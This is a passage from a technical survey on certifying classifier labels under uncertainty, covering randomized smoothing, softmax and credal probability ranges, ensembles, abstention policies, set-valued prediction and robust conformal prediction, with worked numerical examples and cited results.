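| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

A radius of 2 would take about 218,000 samples. Increasing the noise level σ raises the limit proportionally, but it also hides more of the image and lowers accuracy.

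Returning a label without a radius takes far fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues do this by comparing the counts of the two leading classes and abstaining if the lead could be due to chance. If all 100 copies are classified as one of these two, the leader needs at least 67. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the program abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

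### Sharing the risk among classes

Bounding the rivals separately avoids the shortcut, but each bound adds a chance of error. The Bonferroni correction divides the total risk α by the number of bounds, which widens every range. Delattre and colleagues apply it to all c classes, so each bound has a risk of α/c.

The table gives the approximate number of samples needed to separate frequencies of 46% and 42% when the total risk is 0.001 and the sampled shares match the true frequencies.

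| Risk for each bound | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| α/2 | 6,700 |
| α/3 | 7,100 |
| α/10 | 8,500 |
| α/1,000 | 13,900 |

Delattre and colleagues use a first sample to sort the classes into groups, which avoids dividing the risk by 1,000 on ImageNet. An upper bound on a group's frequency also bounds the frequency of every class in it. The two most frequent classes each form a group, and the rest form a third. If the third group has a higher count than the second class, the program removes the group's largest classes one at a time until its count is no longer higher. The method typically ends with three to five groups, counting the top class as one. In their tests, the shortcut worked better than separate bounds when there was little noise but worse when there was a lot. Grouping came close to whichever was better.

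Delattre and colleagues reject using α/2 and give a counterexample in which it provides less than the promised confidence. Their objection matters if the same sample both picks the classes and sets the bounds. If a separate sample picked A, α/2 is enough, provided that pB is the largest upper bound among all the rivals. The true runner-up is one fixed class whose upper bound is too low with probability at most α/2, and pB is at least as high as that bound.

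### Identifying the runner-up

In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) use statistical tests to find the runner-up before bounding its frequency. They increase the first sample from 100 to 1,000 copies and test whether the top class really leads the second, then whether the second really leads the third. If both tests succeed, new samples give a lower bound for the first class and an upper bound for the second, each with a risk of α/2. Otherwise the program uses the shortcut or, if no winner is clear, abstains.

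The second test succeeded for about 30% of images. Däubener and colleagues describe the resulting gains in certified accuracy as minor. Small gains are expected because the runner-up's exact share matters little when A's frequency is high. If pA is 0.99 and σ is 0.5, the shortcut gives a radius of 1.16, and lowering pB from 0.01 to 0.005 raises it only to 1.23. The second test mainly helps images like the third case, which would otherwise get no certificate.

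The stated risk of 0.001 also seems too low for this procedure. The tests can misidentify the runner-up and the bounds can fail, each with probability α, so the total risk could reach 2α, or 0.002. Using the largest upper bound among all rivals would avoid the problem.

The same work reports radii up to 20.93% larger on average, but for a weaker guarantee. The base classifier may answer "uncertain", and the guarantee is only that the smoothed classifier returns either A or "uncertain" for any change within the radius. If A has a frequency of 0.45, "uncertain" 0.15 and B 0.30, this radius is 0.19 for σ = 0.5, compared with 0.10 if the smoothed classifier must return A.

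### Certified accuracy since 2019

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correct at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0, choosing the best σ for each radius. Later methods often remove the noise before classifying. A 2023 method by Carlini and colleagues removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images, then runs an ordinary classifier on the result.

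In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level σ for each image. The program certifies this choice too, so a small change to the image can't alter σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and each certificate gets half of the total risk. The table compares the method's certified accuracy on ImageNet with that of fixed noise levels and of Multiscale, an earlier method that also adapts σ. Each certificate uses 10,000 samples.

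| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Denoising, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

At the three middle radii, dual smoothing beats Multiscale, but a fixed σ of 0.5 beats both. Dual smoothing can still certify some images with one classifier beyond a radius of 1.60, the limit for a fixed σ of 0.5. It took 22.58 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing.

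The CIFAR-10 results allow a rough comparison with networks trained on score ranges. With σ = 0.25, denoising certified 57.02% of images at a radius of 0.5, and a ball of that radius contains the whole box for ε = 2/255. The best networks in the previous section reached about 65% on that box, but they classified about 80% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 86.61% for denoising. For ε = 8/255, the ball needs a radius of 1.74 to contain the box. The best result that Sun and colleagues list at 1.75 is 8.83%, far below the 35% to 40% for networks built for that box. The comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage because the ball also contains many images outside the box.

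To reduce computation, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train a single network to give noisy and clean versions of an image similar internal values, so it needs no separate denoiser (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*). They report that its certified accuracy on ImageNet is 5.3% higher on average than that of Carlini and colleagues' method, with 85 times less computation. A slower diffusion method took 52 minutes to certify one image.

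*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula. The method treats the network as linear near the input and approximates the resulting distribution of class probabilities. The paper reports higher certified accuracy and nearly ten times faster certification than standard smoothing. Because a linear approximation is not itself a bound, the guarantee depends on how the method accounts for the approximation's error.

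### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to a single run of the base network, which may assign a different label to the original image or to a slightly altered copy. A system is covered by the certificate only if it classifies noisy copies and takes a vote every time it runs.

Each certificate also has a small chance of being false. With α = 0.001, a test of 10,000 images would produce at most 10 false certificates on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks whose guarantees involve no chance, argues that even this risk makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing it would take many more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated. When every copy receives the same label, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius. Cohen and colleagues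 also found that certified accuracy changed little with α.

A running system can also abstain inside the certified radius, because it estimates the smoothed classifier's label from a limited number of copies. In the first case above, an attacker who moves the image by 0.40 could lower A's frequency to 0.52 and raise B's to 0.48. A would still be the smoothed classifier's label, as the certificate guarantees, but a system that votes over 100 copies would almost always abstain.

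## What do overlapping probability ranges say about the label?

A certified label can look doubtful after a program converts score ranges into probability ranges, because the probability ranges can overlap even when the score ranges do not.

### From score ranges to probability ranges

Most classifiers convert scores with the softmax function:

probability of k = e^(score of k) ÷ (sum of e^(score of j) over all classes j).

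The probability of a class rises with its own score and falls when a rival's score rises. Its lowest value therefore combines its own lower score with its rivals' upper scores, and its highest value does the opposite:

lowest probability of k = e^L(k) ÷ (e^L(k) + sum of e^U(j) over every other class j)

highest probability of k = e^U(k) ÷ (e^U(k) + sum of e^L(j) over every other class j)

Sound score ranges give sound probability ranges. Here is an example with three classes.

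| Class | Score range | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [2, 3] | 0.356 | 0.881 |
| B | [1, 1.9] | 0.092 | 0.475 |
| C | [−5, 1.9] | 0.0003 | 0.398 |

A is certified because its lower score bound, 2, is above the upper bound of 1.9 for both B and C. Its probability range still overlaps both of theirs. The overlap with B arises because the ends of the two ranges require different scores for C. A's probability falls to 0.356 only if C scores 1.9, and B's rises to 0.475 only if C scores −5, so the two probabilities cannot occur together.

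In any single case, dividing A's probability by B's cancels the sum in the softmax formula and leaves e^(score of A − score of B). The score difference is at least 0.1, so A is at least 1.105 times as probable as B. Comparing probabilities case by case is therefore equivalent to the margin test on scores.

Converting score ranges to probability ranges can lose a certificate but never create a false one. If the score ranges of A and B overlap, A's lower score is no higher than B's upper score. Those two scores give A a probability no higher than B's, so the probability ranges overlap too. With only two classes, the conversion loses nothing, because A's lowest probability and B's highest come from the same pair of scores. With more classes, a program that has the scores should compare the score ranges instead.

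### Using the fact that probabilities sum to one

Some methods bound each class's probability separately, without using the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose such a method gives A [0.30, 0.80], B [0.10, 0.35] and C [0.05, 0.15]. The ranges of A and B overlap between 0.30 and 0.35. But B and C together can have at most 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50, so A must have at least 0.50. That is above B's maximum of 0.35, so A is certified if the original ranges were sound.

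The general rule comes from work on probability intervals by De Campos and colleagues in 1994, which Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues (2024), in *CreINNs*, apply to neural networks:

new lower bound of k = the larger of L(k) and 1 − (sum of U(j) over every other class j)

new upper bound of k = the smaller of U(k) and 1 − (sum of L(j) over every other class j)

In this rule, L and U are bounds on probabilities. The lower bounds must add up to at most one and the upper bounds to at least one, since otherwise no distribution fits the ranges. One pass through the classes is enough to compute the new bounds, which are called reachable because at least one distribution within the ranges attains each of them.

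The rule can't help certify the label in the softmax example. B and C could have at most 0.475 + 0.398 = 0.873 together, which would leave A with at least 0.127, well below its existing lower bound of 0.356. Softmax ranges are always reachable, because each endpoint comes from an actual set of scores.

### Comparing classes within a credal set

A credal set is a set of probability distributions over the classes, used when there is no good reason to choose a single distribution. It is usually convex, meaning it also contains every mixture, or weighted average, of its members. One common type, the box credal set, contains every distribution that keeps each class's probability within its range. Another, the convex hull, contains only the mixtures of some given distributions, such as the outputs of several models.

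Take two models that give the classes A, B and C these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Range | [0.40, 0.55] | [0.30, 0.45] | [0, 0.30] |

Interval dominance, the rule for possible labels from the first section, compares the separate ranges. It rules out C but keeps both A and B, because their ranges overlap between 0.40 and 0.45.

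Maximality excludes a class if another class is more probable under every distribution in the set. Here A leads B by 0.10 in both models, and so in every mixture of them. A's lead over C is 0.55 in one model and 0.10 in the other, so it is also positive in every mixture, and maximality leaves only A.

This result holds for the convex hull but not for the box. The box also contains (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), under which B is the most probable class, although neither model nor any mixture of the two produces that distribution. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) points out that different credal sets can have the same lower and upper probabilities. A program that keeps only the ranges therefore loses the information needed to certify A.

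For a box with reachable bounds, maximality never excludes more classes than interval dominance. If A is at its lower bound and B is at its upper bound, the other classes can always share the remaining probability without leaving their own ranges, because the bounds are reachable. The two bounds can therefore occur together, so A's lower bound minus B's upper bound is the smallest value of A minus B in the box.

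Maximality is easy to check for a convex hull. The difference between two classes' probabilities in a mixture is the average of their differences in the original distributions, weighted as in the mixture. The difference is therefore lowest at one of the original distributions, so a program only has to compare the classes in those.

### When no distribution favours a class

Maximality, like the comparison of margins, can keep a class that never has the highest probability. Suppose two models give classes A, B and C the probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.30, 0.60). Neither A nor C beats B in both models, so maximality keeps B. Yet every mixture of the two models gives B exactly 0.30 and splits the other 0.70 between A and C, so at least one of them always has 0.35 or more and beats B.

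E-admissibility removes B because it keeps a class only if that class has the highest probability, possibly tied, under at least one distribution in the set. If the set is a convex hull, a program can check a class by using linear programming to search for mixing weights that give it the highest probability.

Every E-admissible class also passes maximality, and every class that passes maximality also passes interval dominance. Maximality and E-admissibility always agree on whether one label is certain. If A is the only E-admissible class, it has the highest probability under every distribution, so maximality rules out every other class. When more than one class remains, the two rules can keep different classes, but only in problems with three or more classes.

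Whether mixtures belong in the set depends on whether the system averages the two models or runs only one of them. Suppose the models give (0.50, 0.35, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.35, 0.50) for classes A, B and C. Neither model predicts B, but their average is (0.325, 0.35, 0.325), so a system that averages them would return B. If the system runs only one model, and nobody knows which, including mixtures adds B even though the system will never return it. Including mixtures can therefore lengthen the list of E-admissible classes, but it cannot remove a certificate, because a class that comes first in both models also comes first in every mixture.

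### Guaranteed ranges and estimates

Neural networks that output credal sets are mostly designed to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about which model is right, and not to certify labels. Most of their probability ranges are estimates, which may leave out a distribution under which another class is the most probable. The label is therefore not certified even when the estimated ranges do not overlap.

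| How a method produces its ranges | What it guarantees they contain |
|---|---|
| Worst-case softmax on sound score ranges | Every probability that can occur in the uncertainty set |
| Interval network with softmax at the rivals' midpoints | The class's probability when every rival has its midpoint score |
| Lowest and highest values in an ensemble | The members' probabilities and their averages |
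| Ensemble trained to chosen likelihood levels | The same, but not the probabilities of every plausible model |
| Shifts to the scores of one trained model | The class's probability for every permitted shift of its own score |
| Conformal prediction | The true distribution, for a chosen share of new examples |

Researchers often test such methods on out-of-distribution detection. For example, they train a network on CIFAR-10 photographs, then show it CIFAR-10 test photographs mixed with pictures of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. The network should be more uncertain about the house numbers. Researchers usually measure uncertainty as the highest entropy in the credal set minus the lowest, where entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread over the classes. The test score, called AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar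 one, so random guessing would score 50%.

### Interval networks

Wang and colleagues propose the CreINN, a network that stores each weight as a range and computes score ranges by interval arithmetic. It then applies a modified softmax. To calculate a class's lower probability, this function uses the lower end of that class's score range and the midpoint of every other class's range, instead of the upper end.

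With the scores from the first example, this function gives A the range [0.62, 0.82] and B the range [0.18, 0.35]. The ranges do not overlap, and A is certain to be the label. But the true probability of A can be as low as 0.356, so the range is not sound. Wang and colleagues state that every ordinary network with weights inside the intervals gives each class a probability inside its range. Their proof varies only one class's score and holds its rivals at their midpoints, so it does not establish this claim.

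Their normalisation step for deep networks can also break the guarantee before softmax is applied. It rescales the centre and radius of each range separately and subtracts the average radius, which can make a range too narrow to contain all the values it should.

To choose a label, a CreINN moves every class the same fraction of the way from its lower to its upper probability, using the fraction that makes the results add to one. For the ranges [0.50, 0.80], [0.10, 0.35] and [0.05, 0.15], the fraction is 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 54%, which gives roughly 0.66, 0.23 and 0.10. This calculation, called the intersection probability, can produce a single label even when the ranges overlap.

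On CIFAR-10, CreINNs classified 84.2% of images correctly on average, compared with 81.4% for ordinary networks of the same design. Their AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images was 72.7%. Averaging the ranges of five CreINNs raised the AUROC to 79.1%, close to the 78.3% for an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. Two kinds of Bayesian ensemble reached 83.8% and 84.5%. A CreINN took about 4.6 times as long to run as an ordinary network, while two Bayesian networks that draw repeated samples took more than 120 times as long.

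### Ranges from ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) presents the credal wrapper, a method that gives each class a range from the lowest to the highest probability any member of the ensemble gives it. If three weather models give rain probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the range for rain is [0.1, 0.7].

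The range covers the members but gives little information about other networks. Suppose five networks differ only in the random choices made during training. A sixth trained the same way is equally likely to take any of the six places when all six are ranked by the probability they give A. It therefore has a one-in-three chance of ranking first or last, outside the range of the other five. With 20 members, the chance is 2 in 21, or about 9.5%.

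The wrapper is still useful for measuring disagreement. For ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC against SVHN was 93.77%, compared with 89.58% for the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty based on averaging. Both measures used the same networks, so the improvement came entirely from how the wrapper measured their disagreement. On a harder test with ImageNet photographs, the AUROC rose only from 65.70% to 66.20%.

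*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement between such networks mainly reflects the randomness of training. Its method, CreDRO, also prepares the members for different degrees of change between the training data and future data. At each training step, each member learns from a fixed share of the images, those on which it has the highest loss. In an ensemble of five, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. CreDRO then takes the lowest and highest probabilities, as the wrapper does.

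With 20 members, CreDRO reached an AUROC of 97.4% against SVHN, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Averaging the CreDRO members' probabilities also gave slightly higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, 96.37% versus 95.69%. These results support the training method, but the ranges cover only the predictions of the networks in the ensemble.

The same experiments compared box credal sets with convex hulls. The box had the higher AUROC in every test, with 97.4% versus 97.2% against SVHN with 20 members, and 96.6% versus 96.0% with five. The distributions that the box adds tend to increase the measured uncertainty more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. They can also prevent maximality from certifying a label, as in the example with two models, so a credal set that is better for detecting unfamiliar images can be worse for determining which class ranks first.

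### Ranges from plausible models

Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, start by defining which models are plausible. The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the labels in the training data. Its relative likelihood is that number divided by the likelihood of the best-fitting model:

relative likelihood = likelihood of the model ÷ highest likelihood of any model.

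A model is plausible if its relative likelihood is at least a chosen threshold. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. The best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6, and a fair coin has a relative likelihood of

(0.5^6 × 0.5^4) ÷ (0.6^6 × 0.4^4) = 0.82.

With a threshold of 0.9, the plausible chances of heads run from about 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes the fair coin. A threshold of 0.8 widens the range to about 0.49 to 0.70, which includes it. So even an exactly calculated range can exclude the true chance of heads if the threshold is too high.

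No program can examine every plausible neural network, so Löhr and colleagues train an ensemble. They stop training each member at a different relative likelihood between the threshold and one. To make the members' predictions differ more, they initialize each member to give one class a high probability, and vary that class across the ensemble. Each class's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that the members give it. Other plausible networks may give probabilities outside these ranges.

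The tests of the ranges used data in which many people had labelled each item, including CIFAR-10 photographs and sentence pairs with 100 labels each. The distribution of people's answers served as the truth. Coverage is the share of items for which the credal set contains this distribution, and efficiency is one minus the average width of the ranges. Lowering the threshold increased coverage and reduced efficiency. On the sentence pairs, the method could reach high coverage, while another ensemble method with an adjustable setting stayed at low coverage.

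The wider ranges were worse for detecting unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10 when the unfamiliar images came from SVHN and from CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 other classes.

| Likelihood threshold | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.8 | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 73.9% | 79.6% |
| 0.2 | 58.2% | 70.0% |

A low threshold includes poorly fitting models whose predictions differ even on familiar images, so familiar and unfamiliar images become harder to tell apart. The best threshold depends on whether the ranges need to contain the true distribution or to flag unfamiliar inputs.

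Training an ensemble is impractical for very large models. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one trained model and its scores. The method adds the same constant to one class's score on every training example and measures how much the likelihood falls. It searches for the largest increase and the largest decrease that keep the relative likelihood above the threshold. Applying those two shifts to a new input gives the class's highest and lowest probability.

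For example, suppose the scores for a new input are A 2, B 1 and C 0, and each score may shift by up to 0.5 in either direction. Shifting one score at a time gives a probability range of 0.55 to 0.77 for A and 0.16 to 0.35 for B. These ranges are separate, but lowering A's score and raising B's by 0.5 at the same time would make the two classes tie at 0.45, outside both ranges. Whether this joint shift is plausible depends on the training data, and the calculation does not check it.

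Hofman and colleagues show that the endpoints of the probability ranges are exact when only one class's score may shift. If all the scores may shift together, standard solvers can reliably find the highest probability because the problem is convex. The problem of finding the lowest is generally not convex, so they use single-class shifts in their experiments.

On CIFAR-10, decalibration balanced coverage and efficiency better than three earlier methods. It also beat the relative-likelihood ensembles where coverage was high. It was slightly worse than the ensembles at out-of-distribution detection, but it needed only one trained network, while they used, for example, ten. Hofman and colleagues also applied it without retraining to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and TabPFN, a model for tables of data. When CLIP misclassified a photograph of a ship in a dock, the method gave fairly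 high upper probabilities to ship, truck and automobile.

The researchers measured coverage after the fact in these experiments, and another dataset could give a different figure. Hofman and colleagues note that conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to choose the size of each credal set, can guarantee coverage from a finite number of examples. That guarantee applies to the share of new examples from the same source whose true distribution lies in the set. It does not certify the label of any particular image, because that image's set may not contain its true distribution.

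## What can a system do when several labels remain possible?

A system that cannot certify a label can return the top-scoring label, abstain, return all the labels that remain possible, or check whether all of those labels would lead to the same action. The best response depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with no answer, and on whether anyone may be altering the inputs.

### Returning the top label anyway

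Most classifiers return the top label without computing any bounds. A common safeguard is to accept that label only when the model gives it a high probability. But that probability comes from a single model, and another model that fits the data equally well may give a different label.

Bhupatiraju (2026), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment*, compared confidence with certification on 6,000 immune cells from a study of spinal cord injury in mice. The software uses measurements of each cell's gene activity to estimate how likely the cell is to develop towards each of two end states, or fates. Bhupatiraju kept the measurements fixed and varied the software's settings, such as the number of genes it uses, the number of neighbours it links to each cell, and the random seed. Based on a statistical test, 25 configurations fitted the data acceptably compared with the baseline. A cell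 counts as certified if all 25 give it the same fate.

| | Certified | Uncertified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 1,299 | 201 | 1,500 |
| Lower confidence | 4,466 | 34 | 4,500 |
| Total | 5,765 | 235 | 6,000 |

"High confidence" means the top quarter of cells, so 1,500 cells qualify whatever the data. This explains most of the 4,466 certified cells without high confidence, since 96% of cells were certified but only 25% could have high confidence. The 201 high-confidence cells that were not certified are more informative. They make up 13.4% of the high-confidence group, while only 0.8% of the other cells were uncertified, so the high-confidence labels were less stable.

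The cut-off may be partly responsible, because the baseline gave nearly all cells similar confidence. Confidence also depended heavily on the settings. The margin was above 0.5 for 2.5% of cells under one configuration and for all cells under another.

The certificates cover only the configurations tested, so an untested setting between two of them could change a certified fate. When Bhupatiraju added 12 configurations of a second algorithm, the uncertified share rose from about 4% to 20.4%. The cells' true fates are also unknown, so the table cannot show how many of the 201 labels were wrong.

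Simulated cells with known fates provide a better test of correctness. The software misassigned 28.5% of uncertified cells and 4.9% of certified ones, so certified labels were more reliable. But the baseline's own margin ranked individual cells much better than the lowest margin across all configurations. A random misassigned cell had a lower baseline margin than a random correct one 96.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the lowest margin. Bhupatiraju attributes this to the lowest margin depending on whichever configuration disagrees most, which may provide little information about the cell.

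A single preprint suggests using certification to find stable labels and confidence to estimate which labels are right. However, it is about two-way decisions, and correcting a software error in an earlier version substantially changed its simulation results.

### The cost of abstaining

Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs. It certifies 700 labels, of which 690 are right. On the other 300 inputs, the top label is right 240 times. An error has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of c.

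| Policy | Errors | Abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always return the top label | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Abstain on uncertified inputs | 10 | 300 | 10 + 300c |

If a wrong label has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of c, abstaining on the 300 inputs gives a lower total penalty than assigning the top label when c is below 60/300, or 0.2. More generally, abstaining on an input is better when c is less than the probability that the top label is wrong.

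The policy can use confidence to abstain more selectively. Suppose confidence splits the 300 inputs into a group of 200, where 190 top labels are correct, and a group of 100, where only 50 are. If c is 0.1, abstaining only on the second group gives a total loss of 30, compared with 40 for abstaining on all 300.

This calculation assumes that nobody alters the inputs. If an attacker can make all 300 top labels wrong, always answering gives a total loss of 310, and abstaining gives a lower loss for any c below 1. This is the worst case, because some uncertified labels may stay the same throughout the uncertainty set. If the attacker reaches only a random 10% of inputs, the break-even value of c is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

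An attacker may also try to cause abstentions. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that a running system has only the input it receives, so its certificate must cover every original that could have produced that input. For pixel changes of up to ε, these originals form the usual set centred on the received image. If an attacker can insert words into a text, the certificate must instead cover the texts made by deleting words from the received one.

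A verifier may certify an image but not a slightly altered copy, even if both have the same label. If an attacker could force abstentions on all 690 correctly certified inputs, the break-even cost would fall from 1 to about 0.3. If the label stays the same everywhere within 2ε of the original image, a complete verifier with enough time will still certify it after any change of up to ε, because the set of size ε around the altered image lies inside the set of size 2ε around the original.

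Test results should include abstentions. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses randomized smoothing to limit what a model's answers reveal about its inputs, counts each failed certification as an abstention because leaving it out would overstate the guarantee. In the paper's attack tests, however, the system always returns a label, so that no attack fails simply because the system abstained.

### Networks with a reject output

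A network can also learn when to abstain. Its designers add a "reject" output alongside the class outputs, and the system abstains when "reject" scores highest.

Suppose the score ranges are A [2, 5], B [1, 3], C [0.5, 1.5] and reject [3.2, 4]. Reject always scores higher than B and C, so at every point in the uncertainty set the network either returns A or abstains. If the true label is A, no allowed change can produce a wrong label, even though A's range overlaps B's. This resembles the weaker guarantee described earlier for smoothed classifiers that may answer "uncertain".

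A network that rejects every input would meet this guarantee but be useless. A test therefore also needs to measure how many unaltered inputs the network classifies correctly.

*Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) starts with a simpler rule than its main method: an adversarially trained classifier abstains near the boundary between two classes. Suppose the input is a single number x, the true class is A when x is positive and B when it is negative, and the system abstains when x is within ε of zero. An attacker who moves x by less than ε cannot make the system answer B for an input whose true class is A, because the system answers B only when x is below −ε. But the system also abstains on unaltered inputs within ε of zero. The paper's main method, CARL, learns the classifier and the abstention region together.

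Widening the zone where a system abstains protects against larger changes to the input but rejects more ordinary inputs. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that there is a trade-off between robustness and performance on ordinary inputs, no matter which algorithm chooses the zone.

### Certifying a group of labels

Several labels may lead to the same action. If A means "truck", B means "bus" and a driving system brakes for both, it can brake without determining which label is right. With the ranges A [2, 5], B [1, 3] and C [0.5, 1.5], neither A nor B is certified, but C is impossible, so the decision to brake is certified.

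For a group G, the test on separate ranges is:

largest L(j) among classes j in G > U(k) for every class k outside G.

The list of possible labels always passes this test, and no smaller group does. An action is therefore certified when it is the right action for every possible label.

Comparing scores on the same input can certify more groups. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and the scores are A = x, B = −x and C = −0.5. A loses to C when x is below −0.5, and B loses to C when x is above 0.5, so neither always beats C. But the higher of A and B is never below zero, so one of them always wins. A verifier can check this by adding a small calculation to the network, since

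higher of A and B = A + ReLU(B − A).

It then needs only a positive lower bound on this value minus C's score.

The certificate applies to a system that chooses a label first and then looks up the action. A system that adds up the label probabilities for each action can behave differently. If the probabilities are 0.3 for truck, 0.3 for bus and 0.4 for empty road, the top label is "empty road", but braking has a total of 0.6 because it is the action for both truck and bus. A system that uses these totals needs a certificate for them.

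### Scoring a set of labels

If the labels call for different actions, the system can return all of them and let a person or another program choose. Ordinary accuracy cannot score a set of labels. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) defines *discounted accuracy*, which gives a set of m labels a score of 1/m if it contains the true label and 0 otherwise. A single correct label scores 1, and a pair that contains the true label scores 0.5.

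If the class probabilities are known, a set of labels can't have a higher expected score on this measure than the top label alone. A set's expected score is the average probability of its labels, which can't exceed the highest class probability. For probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the top label has an expected score of 0.55, and the set of the top two labels has 0.45.

*Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) illustrates the problem with two doctors, one who guesses between two diseases and one who always names both. Both have an expected discounted accuracy of 1/2, but a hospital may well prefer the doctor who admits the doubt. Both papers therefore raise the value of a correct pair to between 0.65 and 0.80. In the example above, the pair's expected value becomes 0.585 or 0.72, both better than guessing.

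In the 1,000-input example, suppose each of the 300 uncertified inputs has two possible labels and the true label is one of them for 285 inputs. Returning both labels would score 142.5 by discounted accuracy, about 185 if a pair containing the true label is worth 0.65, and 228 if it is worth 0.80. Returning only the top label would score higher, at 240. If an attacker made every top label wrong, the top-label score would fall to zero. The lists of possible labels would still contain the true label for at least 240 inputs, because each list includes the label that the classifier gives the unaltered input. If each list still had two labels, the lists would score at least 120 by discounted accuracy.

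Finding the best set takes little computation when the probabilities are known, because the best set of any given size contains the most probable labels. According to *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026), the time for K classes grows as K log K, roughly the same as for sorting them. It is harder to decide how much value to give a pair of labels that includes the correct one, because that depends on the user. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes two procedures for finding out how users weigh accuracy against the size of the set.

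### Sets that contain the true label at a chosen rate

The list of possible labels may leave out the true one. In the 1,000-input example, 10 of the certified inputs each have a list with only one label, and that label is wrong.

Conformal prediction uses examples with known labels to build sets that contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It measures how poorly a label fits an input by its nonconformity, often one minus the probability that the classifier gives the label. The usual procedure, with an error rate of α, is:

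1. The program takes n examples that played no part in training and computes the nonconformity of each true label.
2. It sorts the results and takes the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new input, it returns every label whose nonconformity is at or below the threshold.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If this is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15, so an input with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 gets a set of two labels.

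The method assumes that the new example and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The nonconformity of the new example's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This 90% is an average over inputs and calibration samples, and the rate can be lower for a particular class or kind of image.

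### Adding score bounds to conformal prediction

An attack breaks exchangeability because it changes the new input but not the calibration examples. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) restores the guarantee with bounds from neural network verifiers. Its method, VRCP, has two versions. VRCP-I computes bounds for each new input and includes a label if its highest possible probability is large enough. VRCP-C instead computes bounds for the calibration examples and uses the lowest possible probability of each true label to set a looser threshold.

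Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the probability ranges for a received input are A [0.45, 0.72], B [0.15, 0.35], C [0.05, 0.17] and D [0.02, 0.09]. VRCP-I returns A, B and C, because each could have a probability of at least 0.15 (1 − 0.85). The original input is within ε of the received one, so the ranges include its probabilities. Any label in the ordinary set for the original input is therefore in the robust set for the received input, so the 90% rate also applies to the robust set.

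The guarantee requires sound bounds, an alteration no larger than ε, and an original input that is exchangeable with the calibration examples. Jeary and colleagues tested the method on images altered by projected gradient descent, with a target rate of 90%. The alterations had a length of at most 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other datasets. Covering the 2/255 box for CIFAR-10 would require a length of 0.43.

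| Method | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | TinyImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 87.8%, 1.7 labels | 89.0%, 6.7 labels | 88.6%, 38.2 labels |
| RSCP+ | 100%, 10 labels | 100%, 100 labels | 100%, 200 labels |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 98.3%, 8.4 labels | 92.5%, 26.4 labels | 93.1%, 90.6 labels |
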